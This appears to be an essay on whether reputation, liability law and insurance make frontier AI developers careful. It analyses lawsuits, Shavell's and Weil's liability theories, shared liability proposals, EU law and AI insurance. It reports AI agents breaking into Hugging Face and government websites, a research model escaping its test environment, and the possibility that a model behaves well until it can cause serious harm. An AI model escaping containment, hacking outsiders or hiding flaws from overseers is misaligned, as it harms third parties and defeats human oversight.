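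OpenAI's sales stalled in the autumn. Its annualised revenue, a full year's sales projected from recent ones, was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Unnamed people told The Wall Street Journal that this was largely because of a lacklustre new model, GPT-6.2, according to the version republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, makes the same connection. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had earlier cited unnamed sources who put recurring revenue near $70 billion at the end of September. Either that figure was too high or it measured something else.

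If the explanation in the Journal is right, customers punished OpenAI within two months because a model disappointed them. There is no comparable sign that they punished it because its agents broke into another company. The phrase "in large part" leaves some room for other causes, and people close to OpenAI may prefer to blame a product rather than the company's reputation. The break-in may even have impressed some buyers. OpenAI is preparing models for the cybersecurity market, where finding weaknesses that others have missed is a selling point.

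### What investors knew

Economists usually measure lost reputation with an event study. They estimate how much market value a company lost just after bad news, beyond what the wider market's movements would predict, and subtract fines, compensation and other direct costs. The remainder is roughly what investors expect the company to lose because customers and partners trust it less.

Nobody could measure a share price reaction for OpenAI or Anthropic in July, because neither had publicly traded shares. Google's parent company did, but it earns most of its money from advertising, so a test incident would barely affect its share price. The closest evidence comes from older industries. In 2005, the economists Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly studied American companies that had broken environmental rules. The companies lost market value, but only about as much as they paid in legal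 penalties, which suggests that investors did not expect many customers to leave. People who live near a polluting factory are seldom its main customers, and the organisations that OpenAI's agents entered were in much the same position. Pollution cases therefore seem a better guide to AI test incidents than car recalls, which affect a company's own customers.

Anthropic's share sale in November is a cruder test, since the company had warned investors of the dangers. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that nearly a third of the 335-page filing was about risk, including the risk that models gain access to other organisations' systems. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reported that Anthropic also cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of unintended results. Investors still bought $81 billion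 of shares, in the largest public offering ever. The price dipped below its starting level, then rose to 45 per cent above it by early December.

That shows investors thought the expected profits outweighed the risks to themselves, which are smaller than the risks to everyone else. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so a disaster that did damage worth ten times Anthropic's value would cost them no more than one that only bankrupted the company.

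OpenAI cut the size of its latest funding round and lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion. Investors told the Journal that they were worried about its finances, and none of the reported worries concerned Hugging Face. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, and its third-quarter operating loss of $10.9 billion slightly exceeded its revenue.

### Pauses, lawsuits and two readings

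OpenAI and Anthropic did restrain themselves. On 20 September, according to California's complaint, an OpenAI research model escaped its test environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, had teams of agents look for ways out of its systems, fixed the flaws they found and resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the pause lasted 11 days by OpenAI's count. OpenAI also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over security concerns, according to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had also delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns.

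People who trust reputation to discipline developers can read this as evidence that it does. Developers published embarrassing details, warned the organisations affected and gave up time in a race. Stable revenue is consistent with this reading, because customers have less reason to leave companies that repair their practices quickly. Anthropic evidently thinks reputation matters commercially. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned investors that failing to manage safety could damage its brand and results, and Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* reports that it also listed its chief executive's reputation among the risks.

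The other reading is that the companies suffered little for harming outsiders. An 11-day pause in training does not interrupt sales. OpenAI released a cheaper model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October, and GPT-6.2 followed within weeks. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research.

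The timing of the September pause offers some support to both sides. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) places OpenAI's announcement after the public learned that its agents had also targeted American government websites, which suggests that OpenAI acted out of embarrassment. But the pause began 11 days before 1 October, on 20 September, the day of the escape, so OpenAI seems to have been reacting to the escape itself. Internal caution is welcome, but it is different from market discipline, and a less cautious company would not have to show it.

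Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed to buy, indicated that it would not sue. A small nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in late September, although it knew of no attack on its own systems. Its founder said he wanted "somebody" to sue. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

Bonta's lawsuit is the more serious threat. He filed it even though AI brought California $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

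Whether developers are legally responsible for such harm is a separate question, but the penalties could be small for a company of OpenAI's size. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court found that each of the two named defendants committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, which OpenAI earned in about five minutes of the third quarter. A court could count the violations differently, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost it far more.

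On the evidence so far, the second reading is more convincing about customers and investors. Companies did respond to the incidents, but fear of regulators, courts and public opinion would explain their response just as well as fear of lost sales. Customers who wanted to reward the most careful developer would also struggle to identify it. The accord that leading developers signed at the White House in September is voluntary and, as PYMNTS reported, does not require them to publish the results of their safety audits.

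## Liability and whether developers can be made to pay

Most of the organisations that OpenAI's agents entered were not its customers, so they could not take their business elsewhere, but they could sue. Liability law lets injured people demand compensation from whoever harmed them, even if they never bought anything from the company. It therefore attaches a financial cost to the harm to outsiders that customers and investors mostly ignored.

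### How liability deters

Courts apply two main liability rules. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its activity causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court considers reasonable. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives (Shavell, 2008, *Liability for accidents*).

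Suppose a company is launching a product that could cause an accident costing its victims $100 million. With no spending on care, the chance of an accident is 10 per cent. Spending $2 million lowers it to 5 per cent, and spending $5 million lowers it to 3 per cent. The cost of care plus expected harm is then $10 million, $7 million and $8 million respectively, so spending $2 million is best for society. Under strict liability, the company pays for both care and accidents, so it also does best by spending $2 million. Under negligence, a well-informed court sets the standard of care at $2 million. The company owes no damages if it meets that standard but expects to pay $10 million if it spends nothing, so it again spends $2 million.

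A court needs to know less to apply strict liability than to apply negligence. It has to establish the harm and who caused it, but not how much care was worthwhile or what care the company took. The company works out how much care is worthwhile, and it knows its product better than any judge or inspector. That is why economists since Shavell have held that liability can work without a regulator who understands the technology.

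Unlike strict liability, negligence can also let a company profit from a launch that harms society overall. Each launch in the example costs society at least $7 million, but a careful company pays only $2 million of that under negligence. If the launch is worth $4 million to the company, it goes ahead and society loses a net $3 million. Shavell notes that the same problem arises wherever courts find a decision hard to judge, including decisions about research and development.

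Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI, thinks this gap matters a great deal for frontier models. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he points out that after a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, never whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects courts to treat AI the same way. A developer that ran the standard tests would probably escape liability when a criminal used its model for a huge scam, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were weak. A Georgia defamation case went roughly this way after ChatGPT falsely accused a radio host, Mark Walters, of embezzlement. In 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because the company had led its industry in reducing such errors and Walters had not shown what a reasonable company would have done differently.

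Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to frontier AI development, as they do to blasting or keeping a tiger. He argues that this would not hold back innovation, because developers and their customers would still go ahead whenever the benefits exceeded the risks. His argument works only if they receive most of the benefits. If an AI system helps discover a drug that soon becomes cheap, much of the gain goes to patients who pay the developer nothing, while the developer still pays for every accident. Strict liability could then stop some worthwhile projects.

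Workers' compensation offers some evidence that liability without proof of fault improves safety. According to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), American law made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in the comparison. Machinery would also have become somewhat safer anyway, but employers who had to pay for injuries had a stronger reason to buy the safer machines.

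In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell compared liability with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Developers know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. Cost also favours liability, since courts spend money only after harm occurs, although Shavell's 2008 survey estimates that legal costs are a dollar or more for each dollar victims receive. For AI, liability is weaker on the other two points, whether developers could pay and whether victims would sue.

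### When the harm exceeds what a developer can pay

Shareholders can lose only what they invested, and a company can lose only what it owns. Economists call a person or company judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explained that such a company takes too little care and takes up risky activities that it would avoid if it had to pay in full.

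Suppose a developer could spend $2 billion on safeguards that cut the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The safeguards would reduce expected harm by $5 billion, so society should want them. But a developer with assets of $50 billion can lose only $50 billion. The safeguards would reduce its expected losses by 0.5 per cent of that, or $0.25 billion, so it would not buy them. Under strict liability, it would need assets of more than $400 billion for the safeguards to save it more than they cost.

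Shavell showed that this problem is smaller under a negligence rule, because a company that takes proper care is not liable. If courts would require the $2 billion safeguards, buying them removes the developer's whole 1 per cent risk of ruin, so they are worth buying for a developer with at least $200 billion of assets.

| Developer's assets | Expected cost without safeguards | Expected cost with safeguards, strict liability | Expected cost with safeguards, negligence |
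|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $2.25 billion | $2 billion |
| $300 billion | $3 billion | $3.5 billion | $2 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $7 billion | $2 billion |

The developer with $300 billion buys the safeguards under negligence but not under strict liability. This is a difficulty for Weil's preference for strict liability. But negligence has the advantage only if courts know which safeguards to require, and nobody yet knows that with much confidence for frontier models.

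Some developers do have a lot to lose. On these figures, OpenAI would buy the safeguards if it were worth its target valuation of $1.25 trillion. But its incentive would be too weak for a larger catastrophe. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Halving a 1 per cent chance of a loss that size is worth $80 billion to society and at most about $6 billion to OpenAI's shareholders. High valuations also depend on expected profits, which can disappear long before any accident. A developer that is running out of money has little left to lose, and so has more reason to take risks.

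Governments sometimes require companies to hold minimum assets or buy liability insurance. According to *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005), these requirements can improve decisions but can also shut out companies with few assets, and insurance weakens the incentive to take care if the insurer cannot observe how careful the company is.

### Suits that fail or come too late

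Companies also discount liability by the chance that nobody will sue them successfully. As with fines, the textbook correction is to raise the penalty. But a company with barely enough money to pay for the harm cannot pay several times that amount, so raising the penalty makes the judgment-proof problem worse.

One obstacle to holding developers liable is proving causation. Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in 2025 after their 16-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed his "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. A jury in such a case has to decide what would have happened without the conversations, and nobody can fully explain why the model replied as it did.

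Developers also replace their products quickly. Bowen Wan's parents allege that GPT-4o advised her to stop taking her epilepsy medication before her death in February 2026. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT one day after she died. OpenAI says newer models handle such cases better.

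Even if the AI system clearly contributed, several companies may share the blame. One company trains a model, another builds an application on it, a third uses the application, and a criminal may then misuse it. California passed a law in 2025 that stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system acted autonomously, but the companies can still dispute which of them was at fault. Weil concedes that some contributions are too indirect for any suit. If a company publishes an open-weight model that helps others catch up, the leading developers may rush out careless products in response. People harmed by those products could not sue the company that published the model. Liability therefore doesn't address part of the competitive pressure that makes races dangerous.

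Harm can also be spread too thinly to justify going to court. In Shavell's example, a precaution costs one hundredth of the harm it would prevent, but if that harm is smaller than the cost of a lawsuit, no victim sues and the company skips the precaution. Collective actions help by joining many small claims, and every European Union country must now provide them for consumers, as The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains. Collective actions would not help with AI-generated misinformation or election interference, for which Weil thinks no individual could sue at all.

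Courts are also slow. Forty-two attorneys general took part in litigation against Meta in 2023 (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). By October 2026, Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026), but teenagers had been using its platforms for well over a decade by then.

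In theory, a late judgment can still deter, because a company that expects to pay in ten years has a reason to be careful today. But a start-up in a race may expect to be dominant or bankrupt by then, and the managers who neglected safety may have left. Late judgments also give other developers poor guidance. A 2028 ruling about a 2024 chatbot would be of little use to a developer trying to contain a swarm of AI agents.

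### Paying for a catastrophe before it happens

Weil would make developers pay for otherwise uninsurable catastrophes in advance, after a warning accident, which is a smaller, recoverable failure that reveals the larger danger in time to act on it. In his example, an AI system recruiting patients for a drug trial has trouble finding them honestly and manipulates people into joining. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. Weil would have the court award ordinary compensation plus punitive damages for the catastrophe that the same flaw could have caused, which no company could have paid for.

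In the earlier example, a 1 per cent chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe amounts to $10 billion of expected harm. If there are 1,000 warning accidents for every catastrophe, the developer can expect ten of them, and an extra $1 billion of damages for each makes it pay the full $10 billion. If there are only ten warning accidents for every catastrophe, each would have to cost an extra $100 billion, which a developer with $50 billion cannot pay. The method works for that developer only if there are at least 20 warning accidents per catastrophe. Weil gives the same limit in general terms and says that if warning accidents are rare, governments may need a backstop, such as approval before release.

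He also points out that a more capable system might behave well until it had a chance to cause serious harm. If so, accidents that could serve as warnings would become rarer as the danger grew. Developers might make this worse, because the cheapest way to avoid punitive damages could be to train away the small visible failures and leave the underlying flaw in place.

Courts would also have to estimate how likely a catastrophe had been and how bad it would have been. Weil acknowledges this and wants researchers to develop methods for it. But strict liability was attractive largely because courts would not need to understand the technology, and his remedy gives up much of that advantage. American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would seldom be lawful, so an extra $1 billion would normally require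 at least $110 million of actual harm. Somebody also has to sue. The July break-in at Hugging Face is a good candidate for a warning accident, but the company does not plan to sue over it.

Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that if one frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot cover the damages, all the others should pay the remainder in proportion to their riskiness. He models this scheme of shared residual liability on the American state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails. Rivals would then have a reason to watch each other, agree on safety practices and share their safety research.

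The size of that incentive depends on how rich the rivals are. Suppose six developers have $50 billion each, and one is considering the $2 billion safeguards. Its own expected saving is still $0.25 billion, because it cannot lose more than it has. The other five together save 0.5 per cent of their $250 billion, or $1.25 billion. The combined saving of $1.5 billion is less than the safeguards cost, so the six would not pay for them even if they acted together. If each had $100 billion, they would save $3 billion in total, and the rivals would have good reason to insist on the safeguards or help pay for them.

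The usual objection is moral hazard, meaning that a company takes more risk when others will bear part of the cost. Friedman's main answer is that rivals should pay only after the responsible company has spent everything it has. He doubts this rule, because bankrupting a developer could scatter its staff or hand its assets to someone less scrupulous. As alternatives, he suggests a fixed monetary trigger or treating the rivals' payments as loans to the responsible company. He adds that moral hazard already exists, since the public bears whatever a developer cannot pay.

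Friedman's formula for riskiness is less convincing. It would use computing power, parameter count and revenue, which mostly measure size, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one. He acknowledges that the scheme fails if courts rarely find developers liable.

The American nuclear industry has had a version of shared liability for decades. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when companies were reluctant to build reactors without a limit on what an accident could cost them. Each large plant must carry private insurance, now about $500 million. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Beyond that the industry owes nothing, and Congress decides what else to do for the victims.

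Price-Anderson solves some of the problems that AI victims face. Its cover pays victims regardless of which company in the supply chain was legally at fault, and after a serious accident operators give up most of their usual defences. Weil objects that a cap on liability makes sense for compensating victims but not for deterring catastrophes. The industry's maximum payment would cover less than 2 per cent of a trillion-dollar loss, so the cap does weaken deterrence. But nuclear power also has a regulator that licenses plants and enforces detailed safety rules, which makes a weak financial incentive less dangerous. Weil thinks nobody can yet write such rules for frontier AI. If he is right, copying the cap would weaken AI developers' incentive to be careful, with no comparable regulation to make up for it.

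### European law

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have made negligence claims easier by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, said the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook. However, the Act sets duties and fines without giving victims a claim to compensation.

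Victims can use the revised Product Liability Directive instead. It covers products, including software and AI systems, that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but need not prove carelessness, as The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains. Courts still have to judge whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, and they can consider its ability to keep learning after release, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Claimants can also recover for medically recognised psychological harm.

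The Directive partly solves the problems of opacity and shared blame. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany's new law also lets courts demand evidence from third parties such as software suppliers. Importers, companies that sell a product under their own brand and anyone who substantially modifies it can all be liable.

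But the protection has large gaps. Only individuals can claim, and a company that sells an AI agent under its brand is liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Manufacturers can also usually argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter a great deal for AI, because developers often discover what a model can do only after releasing it. Some countries are also late in putting the directive into national law. Ireland had not published even a draft law by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

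The Directive would probably not have helped Hugging Face, which is a company and was harmed during an internal test. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability act that covers testing and development as well. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member, discusses the gap left by the withdrawn directive, and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies involved, in an interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

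### American proposals and lawsuits

Americans harmed by AI mostly rely on ordinary state law. Two Senate bills from 2025 would change that. Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley's AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some suits over professional use of their systems if they published certain technical information. Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that Sam Altman has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

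California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that, according to Trout, would have assigned liability for certain catastrophic harms more clearly to developers. During the debate, Anthropic wrote to lawmakers that it preferred holding companies responsible for "actual catastrophes" over enforcement before any harm. Weil considers this position inadequate because nobody can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe. A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 came closer to his view and would have made developers liable for some harms to non-users without proof of negligence.

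On 14 October 2026, eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged self-harm, reinforced delusions and helped users plan violence. They accuse the company of misleading consumers and creating a public nuisance, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). A state can sue over a risk to its residents in general without proving what caused one person's death, so these claims avoid some of the difficulties that families face. The states also want the courts to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of precautionary restriction extraordinary, although here it would be imposed through the ordinary courts. No court had established the allegations when the states sued.

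OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three that combine negligence with product liability and other claims, so the plaintiffs could win even if OpenAI followed standard practice. In similar cases against other companies, settlements have come before verdicts. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, agreed to settle suits by families who blamed Character.AI's chatbots for harming their children. Private settlements compensate the families but give other developers no ruling on what the law requires.

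Copyright owners have done much better. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The claimants did not have to explain how the model worked, because the case against Anthropic rested on the downloads. They also did not have to prove what each copy had cost them, because American copyright law sets a minimum payment for each infringed work. A class action joined claims that few authors could have afforded to bring alone.

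## Insurance and its limits for AI harm

Anthropic agreed to pay its copyright settlement out of its own money, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Usually an insurer would pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites an estimate that liability insurers make 90 per cent of all payments to accident victims. So whether liability makes a company careful depends largely on its insurer.

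Because the insurer pays for accidents, insurance creates moral hazard. Insurers have several ways to limit it, and a determined insurer can use them much as a regulator would:

- They charge careful clients less. Some American car insurers offer discounts to drivers who agree to monitoring. In one study, these drivers were safer than others to begin with and became 30 per cent safer still.
- They inspect clients, and refuse to pay if a client has broken the terms of the policy.
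- They set conditions. Many cyber insurers, for instance, require clients to use a second login check as well as a password.
- They pay for safety research. In 1959 American car insurers founded an institute that went on to rate how well cars protect people in crashes, and insurers later lobbied for compulsory airbags.
- They refuse cover. In 2012 American and European sanctions cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports demand that insurance, and Iran's exports plummeted.

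Once an insurer has sold a policy, it saves money by preventing accidents. But if it spends heavily on making a client safer, a rival can offer that client a cheaper policy the following year. Insurers in competitive markets therefore tend to spend too little on prevention.

### Nuclear plants and computer networks

Nuclear power is the most relevant success for insurance, because insurers there had little data and faced enormous possible losses. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, has a monopoly on some of the cover that the Price-Anderson Act requires. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and bases each plant's premium partly on the results. Plant operators also buy insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual they own.

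By the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of running a reactor. A government report of the time estimated once in every 20,000 years. Trout writes that the insurers' figure was roughly right and that serious safety incidents have since fallen by more than 90 per cent. Federal regulators were supervising the same plants, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to insurers. The insurers also had an easier job than an AI insurer would, because the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places, and a reactor changes little from one inspection to the next.

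In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked, reward companies that adopted them, and update their requirements every year, much faster than Congress could. This did not happen, for reasons Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*.

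Cyber insurers relied mainly on questionnaires to assess clients' security. A company could truthfully answer that it encrypted its data even if it did so badly, or that it used a second login check even if it had forgotten to switch it on for old accounts. Since insurers could not tell good security from bad, most set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so better security earned little or no discount. Insurers also had a reason not to investigate incidents in detail, because people suing their clients might obtain the findings. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and they raised premiums sharply.

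Trout reads the same history more favourably. He points out that in 2017, the year of the destructive NotPetya attack, cyber insurers' loss ratio (the share of premiums paid out in claims) was 32.4 per cent, below the 40 to 60 per cent that insurers normally want. He attributes the ratio's later surge to the pandemic and adds that insurers now scan clients' systems continuously. Insurers did stay profitable, helped, as Trout acknowledges, by excluding many catastrophes. But the loss ratio does not measure whether clients became safer, which is the concern Schwarcz and Wolff raise. Continuous scanning may eventually address that concern.

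### When cover reduces harm

The first of two steps in Trout's framework is to ask whether companies have too little reason to be careful. If they have enough reason, insurance can only add moral hazard. They may have too little because they could not pay for the worst harm, because rivals would share the benefit of their safety research, because they expect a government rescue, or because their managers are overconfident. These problems are worst for rare, very large accidents that hurt outsiders, because customers can punish a company that harms them and companies learn quickly from frequent accidents.

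Studies of pollution insurance broadly fit this pattern. Cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to have made companies less careful, while cover for disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm.

The second step is to ask whether insurers will do enough to outweigh the moral hazard they create. Trout expects the most effort under these conditions:

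- A few large clients hold large policies. Inspecting one big client costs less than inspecting thousands of small ones, and policies above about $100 million get much closer attention.
- The insurer specialises in the industry or is a mutual, and has few competitors to copy its work.
- Liability is clear and strict. Otherwise an insurer may find lawyers a better investment than safety.
- The harm is accidental and appears soon. Insurers handle deliberate attacks badly, and also injuries such as asbestos disease that surface decades later.

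Frontier AI does well on the first step and badly on the second. Trout thinks insurers could help prevent catastrophes such as a model escaping during testing and committing cybercrimes, which is close to what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. But he does not expect developers to buy enough cover voluntarily, or insurers to offer it.

Trout proposes a law that would require only the few leading developers to carry at least roughly $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. It would bar captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because they leave the risk with the same people. Based on talks with insurers, he thinks the ordinary market would not supply much more than $500 million. Developers would then have to form a mutual insurer, or the government would have to push insurers into a joint pool. He warns against a looser law requiring about $100 million of cover from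 many companies, because insurers would set rough prices and wait for claims, and the largest developers would use captives.

Premiums alone would have little effect on the largest risks. In the earlier example, safeguards costing $2 billion halve a 1 per cent chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe. With a $2 billion policy, they reduce the insurer's expected payment from $20 million to $10 million. Even if the premium were 10 per cent of the policy limit and the insurer waived all of it in return for the safeguards, the developer would save only $200 million, a tenth of what the safeguards cost.

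The insurer's main power would be to refuse cover, since a developer could not legally operate without it. That would amount to a privately run licence, which Narayanan and Kapoor would probably oppose. A specialist insurer might use this power more competently than a government office, but a mutual would be owned by the companies it licensed. Trout replies that no single member would control the board and that members would press each other to be careful. He also recognises that where courts judge negligence by industry practice, an insurer without competitors may prefer to keep that practice lax. This is one reason he wants strict liability.

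### One model behind a thousand clients

Insurance works by pooling risks. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 million in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten claims, or $100 million. The standard deviation, which measures how much the total typically varies, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1 claims ($31 million).

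Now suppose that all 1,000 clients rely on the same AI model, which has a 1 per cent chance of failing and harms every client if it does. The expected loss is still $100 million, but the insurer owes either nothing or $10 billion. A loss that affects many insured parties at once is called a correlated loss.

| | Independent losses | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims in a year | $100 million | $100 million |
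| Standard deviation | $31 million | $995 million |
| Chance of a year without claims | about 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Money needed to pay all claims in 199 years out of 200 | about $190 million | $10 billion |

If investors want a return of 5 per cent a year on money that an insurer might lose, keeping $10 billion available costs about $500 million annually, five times the expected claims. Each client would then pay around $600,000 for $10 million of cover, compared with about $105,000 if the losses were independent. Adding clients does not help if they all share a model. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 clients quadruples premiums, but it also quadruples the possible bill, to $40 billion. If the losses were independent, their standard deviation would only double.

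Real clients use several models in different ways, so actual cases fall somewhere between the two columns. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. It caused tens of billions of dollars in damage, of which an estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion was insured. Insurers coped partly because they had covered so little of the damage. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

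### What insurers sold and refused, 2025 to 2026

Many businesses that use AI have insurance for it by accident, because older policies do not mention AI and so may cover harm that it causes. Insurers call this silent cover. In July 2026 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, estimated that silent cover made up more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents.

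Insurers are now trying to remove AI harm from their policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, published forms that exclude harm from generative AI from general liability policies, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. The insurer W.R. Berkley went further, with an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anybody. Courts may not always enforce such broad wording, because they read ambiguous exclusions against the insurer.

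More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. By April, state commissioners had approved over 80 per cent of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries, according to a report in The Information cited by CSIS. An insurer may choose not to use an approved exclusion, and AIG said it had no current plans to use its own. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

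The victim of a rogue AI agent may be better insured than the agent's developer. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, finds that few cyber policies exclude AI attacks so far, so a company in Hugging Face's position might well be able to claim. The agent's operator may struggle to claim, because its cyber policy may not cover damage outside its own systems, and its professional liability policy will generally apply only if the operator did something wrong.

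A few insurers sell policies for AI. Armilla offers up to $25 million per client, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. Munich Re covers errors by AI models, also up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. That is a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement and less than three days of OpenAI's revenue a year later. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist".

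The market offers frontier developers almost no insurance against catastrophes. Trout notes that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. He adds that insurers do not want to sell explicit cover for AI catastrophes, and the coverage limits available in late 2026 suggest that this has not changed. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered instead using captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure.

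The exclusions mostly affect companies that use AI rather than those that build it. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees paid over the previous twelve months. If an AI agent does serious damage, the customer bears most of the cost, and an exclusion means its insurance won't cover it. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, thinks this could improve safety, because customers without cover will want independent tests and clearer standards. That is plausible for how customers use AI. A hospital can require a doctor to check every prescription, but it cannot retrain the model, and there are so few frontier developers that even large customers accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers.

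In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey and Abraham expect worries about insuring AI to prove exaggerated. Cyber insurance also began with tiny policies and is now a $16.5 billion business in the United States. Insurance for ordinary AI errors could well grow similarly, but a larger market would not by itself make frontier developers safer.

### Speed and missing data

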